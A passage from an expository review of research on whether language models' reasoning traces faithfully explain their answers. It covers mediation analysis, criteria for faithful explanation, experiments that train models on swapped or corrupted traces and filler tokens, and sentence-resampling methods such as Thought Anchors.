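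They do not always add up. If the hint alone and the hinted trace alone would each be enough to make the model always choose B, and it would otherwise never do so, then the indirect, direct and total effects are all 100 points. This is overdetermination. Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect from the other end, by keeping the changed question and restoring the original trace:

E[Y(x′, T(x′))] − E[Y(x′, T(x))]

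In the overdetermined case this is zero, because the hint in the question still produces the answer. The same trace can therefore appear to account for all of the effect or none of it, depending on the formula. Reporting both versions reveals the overdetermination.

In a reasoning model, the question stays in the input, so the pass that produces the answer can always attend to it directly. How much the question influences the answer this way depends on the trained weights. Geiger and colleagues say that an intermediate completely mediates an effect when the indirect effect equals the total effect. In that case, a chain from question to trace to answer describes the system without a separate arrow from question to answer.

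Some of the question's direct effect on the answer passes through the positions of the trace without appearing in its words. When a researcher pastes a trace after a different question, the network recomputes the activations at every trace position using the new question. The words stay the same, but any unwritten results about the old question that the activations held are lost. An effect that depends on those results therefore counts as direct, even though it may pass through the position where "511" appears in the trace. This is the right way to count when asking whether the written trace explains the answer, but it doesn't show that the model skipped the computation it was doing at those positions.

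### Seven requirements

Philosophical accounts of mechanism, causal abstraction and mediation together suggest what a researcher should show before saying that a trace explains an answer.

1. The researcher states, before the experiment, which variable each step stands for and which tokens or activations hold its value. Otherwise almost any result can pass for a confirmation.

2. Changing the step changes the answer, or at least the probability of that answer.

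3. The answer changes in the way that the content of the step implies. Replacing 511 with 611 should raise the answer by exactly 100. If the model answers 553 instead, the step mattered, but not in the way the trace describes.

4. Length, format and position do not account for the effect. Extra tokens give a model more computation whatever they say, and deleting a step shortens the trace and moves everything after it. Swapping one three-digit number for another avoids both problems. For a sentence, a fair comparison is a replacement of similar length and style with a different meaning.

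5. Little influence reaches the answer by routes that the trace leaves out. A model that takes the final 5 from the question, and not from its own list of 400, 30 and 5, still calculates much as the trace describes. A model that adds 111 and 435 in its layers, and lets that result outweigh the written steps, does not.

6. The activations carry the stated value, and later passes use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria for this from earlier work. It must be possible to read the value from the activations, removing it must harm the model's performance, and putting in a false value must mislead the model in a predictable way. Reading the value is not enough by itself. In a study of models that reason in vectors, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found that patterns which looked like reasoning also appeared in control models that lacked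 the mechanism supposed to produce them.

7. The result holds for runs that nobody has disturbed. An edited trace may contain an error that the model would not have written, and the model may react to the error by computing the answer in some other way, as Kang and colleagues' addition experiments suggest. One check is to look at mistakes the model makes unprompted. If it writes 521 for 511 in an ordinary run, the later sums should be 10 too high.

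To establish that a step is causally relevant, a researcher must show that changing it changes the answer (2). If the claim is about ordinary use, the result must also hold for undisturbed runs (7). To show that the step's content matters, and not just its presence, the researcher must also rule out the effects of length, format and position (4). An explanation must meet all these conditions and also needs a stated mapping (1), the predicted change (3), little influence from undescribed routes (5) and activations that carry the stated value (6). For example, a garbled phrase that reliably sends the model towards the wrong answer could be causally relevant without explaining anything.

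Because of overdetermination, an answer can stay the same even when a researcher changes a step that contributed to it. Before concluding that the step had no effect, the researcher has to find whatever else is likely to have produced the same answer and change that too.

Most of these requirements are matters of degree, and no one has set a threshold for how much influence a trace can leave undescribed. Geiger and colleagues think the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation, and that some safety applications may need a perfectly faithful interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. An accuracy of 80% is enough for an engineer looking for the step where a calculation went wrong, but not for someone who wants to guarantee that a model never acts on a motive missing from its trace.

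### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even a strict test may fail to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate values.

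The networks were small enough for the researchers to search the possible explanations almost exhaustively. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. When they instead began by searching for subnetworks, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, each with more than 500 consistent interpretations on average. Larger networks allowed more explanations, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid match between algorithm and neurons.

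Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. But training a small network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, and a language model also has to do many things with the same weights.

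The problem is less severe for a trace than for a bare network. Most of the surplus came from Méloux and colleagues' freedom to search over both algorithms and places in the network. A trace supplies one algorithm and puts each value at a known position, so a researcher who tests it isn't picking the best of thousands of candidates. But the researcher regains much of that freedom when looking for the value inside the activations.

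A different algorithm might still match the trace on every edit tried so far. Researchers can test for this by naming the plausible rivals and choosing edits that separate them. For example, a model that skips from 511 to 546 would still write 546 after 541 is changed. Some rivals will match the trace on every possible edit to the text. A network would write 541 whether it added 30 to 511 digit by digit or recalled the sum from memory. The trace doesn't include the method, so both are consistent with its account of the written steps.

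Méloux and colleagues mention a less strict response, accepting any explanation that predicts the system's behaviour and lets people control it. That may satisfy someone who only wants to steer a model. It is less satisfying here because two explanations can predict the same answers but differ on whether the model calculated in the way its trace describes.

### A flexible enough mapping fits anything

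A second objection concerns how researchers translate activations into values. They rarely find a value such as 511 in a single neuron, so they search for a function that extracts it from many neurons together. They usually allow only linear functions, which means they look for the value along certain directions in the space of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm.

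One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. If they do, a powerful enough function can identify the input from the activations, work out what value the algorithm would have at that point, and convert any change to that value back into activations that lead to the right output. The function then does the calculation that is attributed to the network. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random weights, reaching an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on a task that an untrained model cannot do, which was to work out from a sentence who received something.

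Allowing only linear functions blocks this trick, but growing evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, so the restriction could make researchers miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a function to allow.

A trace largely avoids this dilemma at the level of tokens. Reading "611" as 611 is useful because that reading is simple and existed before the experiment, so nobody had to fit it to the data. A private code, such as the shifted Catalan list, could also pass, but the researcher would have to state the rule first and then show that it works on new problems. The risk is greater with phrases like "let me reconsider", because someone who has already seen the results can always find a role for the phrase that fits them.

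For activations, the best defence against an overly flexible mapping is a set of comparisons that such a mapping would fail. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied how language models keep apart, for example, a flower's real colour and its colour in a painting. It allowed only linear mappings, and counted only the margin by which its mapping outperformed random directions and a simpler intervention. It also tested whether directions found for one kind of context, such as a character's beliefs, would control the others, which an overfitted mapping should not do. A researcher who claims to have found where a model stores the running total in an addition trace could test the same directions on subtraction, or on traces with different wording. The researcher should also repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network, because if it succeeds there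 too, the result is not evidence of what the trained model does with the running total.

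## Models trained on wrong or irrelevant traces

Several groups have trained reasoning models on traces that were wrong or belonged to other problems, and the models often got little or no worse. This training should hurt a model that gets its answers by working through each problem in its trace, so the results are the best evidence that useful traces need not be meaningful. The experiments mainly test whether the training text has to make sense. Whether the trained model writes valid traces, and whether its answers depend on what it writes, are separate questions.

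### Mazes and A* search

No program can reliably check the rambling trace of a large model, so Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models on mazes. Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The model reads a description of the grid and has to output a plan, a series of moves through free cells from the start to the goal.

The training traces came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each cell it reaches, A* records the number of steps from the start and an estimate of the steps left, which here is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. It keeps cells it has reached but not yet explored from on an open list, and cells it has finished with on a closed list. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest sum of the two numbers, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it can read off the path that led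 there.

Suppose the start is at (1,3), the goal is at (2,5), and the start's only free neighbours are (1,4) and (0,3). Both are one step from the start, but (1,4) is two steps from the goal and (0,3) is four. Their sums are 3 and 5, so A* explores (1,4) next. The trace records "create 1 4 c1 c2" when (1,4) joins the open list and "close 1 4 c1 c2" when A* closes it.

Because the format is rigid, a program can replay a trace while keeping its own open and closed lists. Valmeekam and colleagues' checker rejects the whole trace if any step enters a wall or closes a cell that is not on the open list, or if the trace never reaches the goal or finds a different path from the plan the model then gives.

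The models used the architecture of the 0.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5, but with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which reduced them to about 380 million parameters. The researchers trained each model from random weights on 500,000 mazes, without any ordinary language. Some models were trained on mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, and others on mazes with randomly scattered walls. The "swapped" training sets paired each maze with its own correct plan but another maze's A* trace. The table shows the percentage of correct plans on 1,000 new mazes of each type. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have no loops, while cave mazes have open chambers and looping corridors.

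| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

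Models trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones in nine of the ten comparisons. On Wilson mazes, swapping the traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. The researchers retrained the scattered-wall models with different starting weights and a different shuffle of the traces, and got similar results.

The swapped models never wrote a valid trace. Of the models trained on correct traces, the Wilson model wrote valid traces for 97.7% of its correct plans on Wilson mazes, and the scattered-wall model did so for 81.1% of its correct plans on scattered-wall mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces. That is too strong for the 97.7% figure, but correct plans do have valid traces less often on harder problems. The researchers trained another model on mazes for which A* needs 1,000 to 3,500 tokens.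 It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. It solved 16.2% of mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of its correct plans had valid traces.

### Why accuracy dips when the traces are mixed

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with only some of the traces swapped. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It was higher when all the traces were correct or all were swapped. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones.

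This may be because a model trained only on correct traces can learn to search in the trace and copy the plan from it, while a model trained only on swapped traces can learn that the trace is unrelated to the maze and work out the plan from the maze. In a mixture, nothing about a maze indicates which kind of trace will follow. The model would have to learn both methods, with fewer examples of each, and tell whether the trace is useful when it writes the plan.

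The researchers also trained the mixed models further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, and the results fit this account. In the model with a quarter of its traces swapped, the share of correct plans with valid traces rose from 84.9% to 91.9%. In the model with three quarters swapped, it fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. Each model moved further towards the kind of trace that was more common in its training data, and accuracy rose to 82.5% in the first model and 91.2% in the second. A more direct test would compare how often a mixed model is right after each kind of trace.

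Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer also improved the unmixed models' accuracy, but it did not reliably make their traces more valid. The Wilson model trained on correct traces rose from 79.9% to 89.6% accuracy on Wilson mazes, while its share of valid traces stayed at about 98%. The scattered-wall model rose from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on its own type of maze, but its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy.

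### Long traces on open mazes

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on correct traces for Wilson mazes and tested it on 100 grids with no walls. Finding a path across an empty grid is trivial, but the model produced a valid plan for only 5 of them. On some, it generated tokens up to its limit of 32,000 without giving a plan.

The length of a trace, which people often take as a sign of how hard the model is working, was a good guide to difficulty on familiar types of maze but not on unfamiliar ones. The lengths of the model's traces and A*'s own had a rank correlation of 0.98 on new Wilson mazes, which were a familiar type, and 0.02 on scattered-wall mazes, which were not. Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. The results support this for unfamiliar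 mazes, but length did track difficulty on familiar ones, which they attribute to approximate recall of the training data. Traces that run to the limit are a special case, because they may be searches that have gone wrong and cannot stop.

### Wrong traces in pretrained models

The maze models had not been trained on English, so words like "create" and "close" had no prior meaning for them. A pretrained language model might depend more on a trace's meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* steps written in English sentences. It solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes after training without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces. On depth-first mazes, it solved 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, respectively.

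Valmeekam and colleagues consider this result largely consistent with their others, because fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model's 1.3%. But fine-tuning on plans alone did too, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces helped a great deal on depth-first mazes, but on cave mazes the model trained without traces did best. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and only needed to learn the answer format.

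Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about short texts. One question asks who else employed a man while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace has the label "during" for how the two jobs overlap, followed by the relevant fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace has the wrong label and an irrelevant job, but the training example still ends with the right answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training.

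| Questions and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping dates, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Overlapping dates, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web searches, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Web searches, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple stories, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
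| Simple stories, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Kambhampati and colleagues cite this study as a case in which incorrect traces outperformed correct ones. They did so in three of the seven comparisons, one of them by less than a point. In five of the seven, training without any trace did best or came within a point of the best result, perhaps because the questions needed only a few facts from the text. If the models didn't need a trace, a bad one could do little damage. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their content. However, by the study's scoring, the two small models trained on incorrect traces for the date questions still cited the right fact 57% and 74% of the time, so their traces were wrong less often than the ones they were trained on.

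A larger experiment concerns distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 mathematical traces by QwQ, a reasoning model. This raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then altered the traces in various ways and trained the model again:

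| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Irrelevant steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters to learning and the content of its steps hardly does. But the order of steps is part of what a trace means. A shuffled proof no longer makes sense, even if every line in it is true. The result for random digits may be explained by Qwen's ability to do arithmetic before this training. It may have kept that ability and learned from the traces only when to check its work and when to start again. Once every digit was random, the training taught it to write random digits, and its score collapsed.

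*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on traces from a reading-comprehension task. Traces that led to incorrect answers produced a significantly worse model than traces that led to correct ones. Unlike Bhambri and colleagues' experiment, this one doesn't separate the effect of a bad trace from that of a bad answer.

### Problems too long for a single pass

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, repeated the maze design with school mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees in it and the number of organs in each manatee. A program generates the problems, so it can check line by line whether a trace uses the right quantities. The training problems needed at most 15 operations,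 and some test problems needed up to 23. Always answering 0 would be correct about 15% of the time.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

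At every level, models trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than those trained without traces. The 82% on familiar problems comes mostly from short ones, which the model could evidently solve without help. On long problems, only models trained on traces with relevant content did much better than always answering 0.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference from mazes. Unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a longer word problem requires more sequential steps, and a single forward pass can carry out only a limited number. If this is right, the content of a trace matters most when a problem is too long to solve in a single pass, as many of the hard problems people give to reasoning models probably are.

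The study also found that traces can be useful without being valid. The model trained with 10% of sentences scrambled never wrote a valid trace, yet did as well as the one trained on correct traces. This result is less surprising given that only the start of each trace was garbled and the names and numbers were still in it. Invalid traces were also common in the model trained on correct ones. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. About half of these traces broke the required format. Nearly all the rest used a wrong quantity in some step, but in most of those cases the quantity happened to equal the right one, or the model later multiplied the result by zero. Such errors matter to an auditor, but they don't suggest that the model reached its answer by a route unrelated to the trace.

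### Dots instead of steps

A more extreme test replaces the steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) traces the history of this idea. In 2023, Tamera Lanham's group replaced the reasoning of commercial language models with dots and found that the dots gave no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use the dots. One task was a version of 3SUM, which requires finding three numbers in a list that add up to a target. A model can check many triples at once, and it did almost as well with dots as with written steps.

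The models had to be trained on written examples that broke the task into parallel parts before they could benefit from the dots. When the examples instead used steps that depended on earlier results, the models did no better with dots than without them on the longer lists. This makes sense because every dot is the same regardless of what the model has computed. Dots give the network more positions for parallel computation, but unlike a written "147", they can't carry a result back to the bottom layer.

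Newer models benefit from filler without special training. Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions linking three facts from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in open models. Dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. On the same task, filler raised the accuracy of the reasoning model Kimi K2.5, tested with its written reasoning switched off, from 31% to 46%. Scrambled counting sequences helped less than orderly ones, and filler placed before the question did not help.

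Brauer and colleagues also examined the activations at the dots, converting each into the tokens it would make most likely as output. When a question asked for a sum, for example of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), they could typically read the first number at the early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers were usually there but the correct sum was missing.

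To test whether the model used this information, they paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the keys and values stored at the dots from the first question to the second. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer to the second question 13% of the time. That answer's average rank among the possible next tokens rose from 96th to 11th. Later computation therefore uses what the network stores at the dots' positions, even though the dots mean nothing to a reader.

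Written reasoning works differently from dots, at least on the equations. Each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it, whereas with dots the values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Kambhampati and colleagues rightly describe training on swapped traces as a causal intervention, but the intervention is on the training data. Each trained maze model then wrote its own trace and plan, and nobody changed the trace before the model wrote the plan. The question-answering, distillation and school mathematics experiments also changed only the training data, not the traces that the trained models wrote. Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure whether a trace faithfully records the computation. Of the studies above, only the one by Brauer and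 colleagues intervened while the model was running, and its models wrote no steps.

These experiments therefore give good evidence that training traces don't always have to be meaningful, and they directly measure how often models write valid traces. They don't show whether a given answer depends on its trace.

The swapped maze models were trained on traces that had no connection with the maze. A model that learned this well would write traces whose words carry no information about the maze, so it could not get its plan from them. It might still use the trace's positions to attend to the maze and compute, as it does at filler dots. Or the traces might have helped only during training, by teaching the model about walls and neighbouring cells. Training on filler of the same length would have helped to separate these possibilities, but none of the training sets included it.

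Another test would be to replace the trace at run time. If the swapped model gave the same plan after any A* trace but failed after an empty one, the plan would depend on having the token positions rather than on the words in them. That conclusion would be less clear after reinforcement learning, which could reward any useful connection between the words and the maze.

A model trained on correct traces might well work differently, by copying its plan from the trace. The swapped model's success shows only that a model can solve mazes another way. In about 8% of the Wilson model's outputs, the trace was a valid A* search but the plan differed from the path the search had found. Those plans did not follow from the trace, but a copying error would produce the same mismatch. A better test would be to change the path in a valid trace and see whether the plan changes too. Researchers have made comparable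 changes to other models' traces. For example, Hao and colleagues inserted hints, and *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) includes tests that replace the trace with an unrelated or empty one just before the model answers.

How far the maze results apply to large reasoning models is also uncertain. Valmeekam and colleagues chose small models and a formal task so that they could check every step, but this left out pretraining on human writing, which is the main reason to expect the words in a trace to have their usual meaning. Their models also learned to imitate traces supplied to them. A reasoning model generates its own traces, so reinforcement learning, unlike imitation of randomly assigned traces, can select for writing down correct intermediate results if doing so helps.

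### Traces as learned additions to the prompt

Valmeekam and colleagues offer the same speculative explanation as the position paper, that a trace is an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. Training would then teach the model a function from each task to an addition that works for it:

PA = f(T, LLM)

Here T is the task, LLM is the model and PA is the added text. The researchers suggest that the added text may bring a problem closer to those the model saw in training. If so, the length of a trace need not reflect the problem's difficulty.

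The swapped traces fit a weaker version of this idea. They had no connection with T, so they can show at most that any text of the right kind helps. In the school mathematics experiment, text of the right kind did not help, and on long problems the added text had to contain relevant quantities. The hypothesis is also compatible with the view that a trace carries intermediate results. Writing "147" in the middle of a long division adds to the prompt and makes the right answer more likely, possibly because a later pass divides by 147. To test whether an addition works through its content, a researcher could give the model a trace from another problem of the same type and length. If accuracy stays the same, the model needs only the general form of the trace. If accuracy falls, something specific to the problem was helping, and the next step is to find which parts of the trace supplied it.

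## Measuring which sentences change the answer by resampling

A researcher can test whether a sentence in a trace affects the answer by having the model generate many continuations from just before the sentence and many from just after it, then comparing the answers. This method, called resampling, intervenes on the traces a trained model writes, whereas the swapped-trace experiments intervened on the training data.

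In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to whole traces and treated sentences as the working parts. A sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. They had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight kinds. The most common were calculations (33%), recalled facts (20%), plans (16%) and expressions of uncertainty (14%), which include backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". They define a thought anchor as a sentence with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace.

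### Forcing an answer and letting the model continue

The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Bogdan and colleagues chose 10 competition problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because resampling can detect an effect only if the answer varies. For each problem they kept one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong one. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. The researchers ignored the part of each trace where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

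An older method cuts the trace after a sentence, adds "Therefore, the final answer is", and makes the model answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence and measured how much the distribution of answers changed from one sentence to the next. They call this change forced-answer importance.

Their own measure, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish its reasoning. For a sentence S, the procedure is:

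1. Cut the trace just before S and generate 100 continuations. Each begins with some replacement sentence T and runs to a final answer.
2. Generate another 100 continuations with S left in place.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations in which T differs in meaning from S. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median for such pairs.
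4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

importance(S) = D[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)], where D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

Here A′ is the answer when T has replaced S, A is the answer when S stays, and the sum runs over all possible answers a. Suppose the model answers 19 in 40% of runs and 20 in the other 60% when T replaces S, and these shares are 90% and 10% when S stays. The importance is then 0.4 · log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75 with natural logarithms.

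Step 3 is needed because a model often writes the same thing again. If 90 of the 100 replacements restated S, the two sets of answers would be nearly the same no matter how much the answer depended on S. But the filter can leave very few continuations, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. Similar vectors also don't guarantee similar meanings. The filter may well treat "511 + 30 = 541" and "511 + 30 = 551" as the same sentence, although the difference could decide the answer.

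Another drawback of KL divergence, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, is that it is never negative, so it does not show whether a sentence moved the model towards a given answer or away from it. It can also rise when probability shifts among answers that are not of interest. They prefer a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage, which is the probability of reaching a chosen answer after the sentence minus the probability just before it. In a geometry problem they studied, one sentence raised the chance of the right answer from 52% to 94%, an advantage of +0.42.

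### Why plans score higher than calculations

Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers. Plans and expressions of uncertainty had the highest counterfactual importance, while calculations and recalled facts scored lower. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The two measures differ because the model's choice of plan often determines the calculation that follows. Suppose a trace contains "Let me convert this to decimal", followed by twenty lines of arithmetic. If the model has to answer right after the plan, it has no result to use and will probably be wrong. The forced answer improves only once the arithmetic is done, so forcing an answer makes the arithmetic look important. In resampling, the model can carry out the plan before it answers. Continuations from just after the plan already tend to reach the right answer,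 and continuations from the middle of the arithmetic differ little from one another. Resampling therefore makes the plan look important.

A low score therefore does not mean that the sentence is unnecessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. A line that works out part of the expression may be necessary, yet its advantage is zero because the model would have written that line, or an equivalent one, anyway. Counterfactual importance is meant to avoid this problem by discarding equivalent replacements, but when nearly all replacements are equivalent, few samples remain to measure it with. Resampling is best at finding the points where a trace could have gone another way, but a mechanistic explanation also has to include the steps that happen every time.

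Du and colleagues seem to overlook this in interpreting one of their results. They sampled 50 continuations from each step in traces by small Qwen3 models. When they switched on Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode, the share of responses in which a correct answer was more likely than not at every step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that reasoning mode helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the probability at the first step is the probability that the model succeeds after writing a trace. A model that needed hundreds of lines of arithmetic, and always got them right, would have a probability near 100% at the first step, before it had solved anything.

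In their data on correct responses by Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were both among the steps most likely to shift the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Steps with shifts this large were rare, making up 1.8% of steps with reasoning mode off and even less with it on. The prominence of plans in *Thought Anchors* may therefore partly reflect the choice of model and of problems that the model solved about half the time.

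Forced answers are still useful for finding when a model can first give its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each step. It typically rises sharply at one point, often in a single step and well before the trace ends, and later steps leave it unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. The steps after that point are good candidates for post-hoc justification. Earlier steps are harder to classify, because a plan can leave the forced answer unchanged and still determine what the model calculates next.

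### Attention to particular sentences

Resampling treats the model as a black box. Bogdan and colleagues added two measures that use its internal workings, the first based on attention. The model has 1,920 attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation, with 40 in each of 48 layers. For each head, they averaged the attention between the tokens of every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but a few, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrate it on a small number of sentences. The researchers identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values.

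The same heads tended to behave this way on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to attend to the same sentences (0.60), but agreement was almost as high among randomly chosen heads (0.45). Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and little to calculations.

Attention alone does not establish influence, so the researchers switched heads off and had the model solve 32 problems, on which its normal accuracy was 64%. Switching off 128 receiver heads made no significant difference. Switching off 256 lowered accuracy to 49%, compared with 53% for other heads from the same layers. The gap was significant only with 512 heads off, more than a quarter of the total. Accuracy was then 28% without receiver heads and 37% without the others. Receiver heads therefore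 seem to matter somewhat more than average, but removing that many heads damages the model in so many ways that the result is little evidence of what they do with the sentences they attend to. It is also unclear whether training a model to reason produces receiver heads. The most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the Qwen reasoning model as in its base model, but the Llama model showed no such difference.

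The remaining measure blocks attention to one sentence in every layer and head while leaving the text unchanged. The researchers then measure how much the model's predictions for each later token change, again using KL divergence, and average the changes over the tokens in each later sentence. This is meant to isolate direct effects. If sentence 5 affects sentence 40 only by leading the model to write sentence 20, blocking attention to sentence 5 should leave the predictions for sentence 40 largely unchanged, because sentence 20 is still there. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that attention to a sentence is never blocked this way in normal use, so the predictions may change partly because the condition is unusual.

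For comparison, they also used resampling to measure the effect of a sentence S on a later sentence. The effect is the probability that the later sentence, or one like it, appears when S is kept, minus the probability when a different sentence replaces S. One trace concerned how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The line "So, the difference is 187 - 98 = 89" raised the probability of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24, and that line raised the probability of a step-by-step review by 0.32. The expression of doubt made a review more likely, as a reader would expect. The trace still ended in a wrong answer because the model had miscounted the fours in the units place. There are 188 fours, so the difference is 90.

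The table gives the average rank correlations between the measures. A value of 1 means that two measures rank the sentences, or pairs of sentences, in the same order.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Blocked attention and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
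| Receiver-head attention and blocked attention | 0.19 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between blocked attention and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different kinds of influence. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so the measures are very probably related. But a correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, and 0.34 means about 12%. That is too little to support the claim in slides by Macar and colleagues that the black-box and white-box methods "converge on same sentences". Some of the disagreement must be noise, and repeating the resampling and comparing the results would show how much. Some of the agreement may be spurious, since a sentence's position in the trace affects its receiver-head score. The methods agree better on broad types of sentence,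 because plans and expressions of uncertainty score higher than calculations on both resampling and receiver-head measures.

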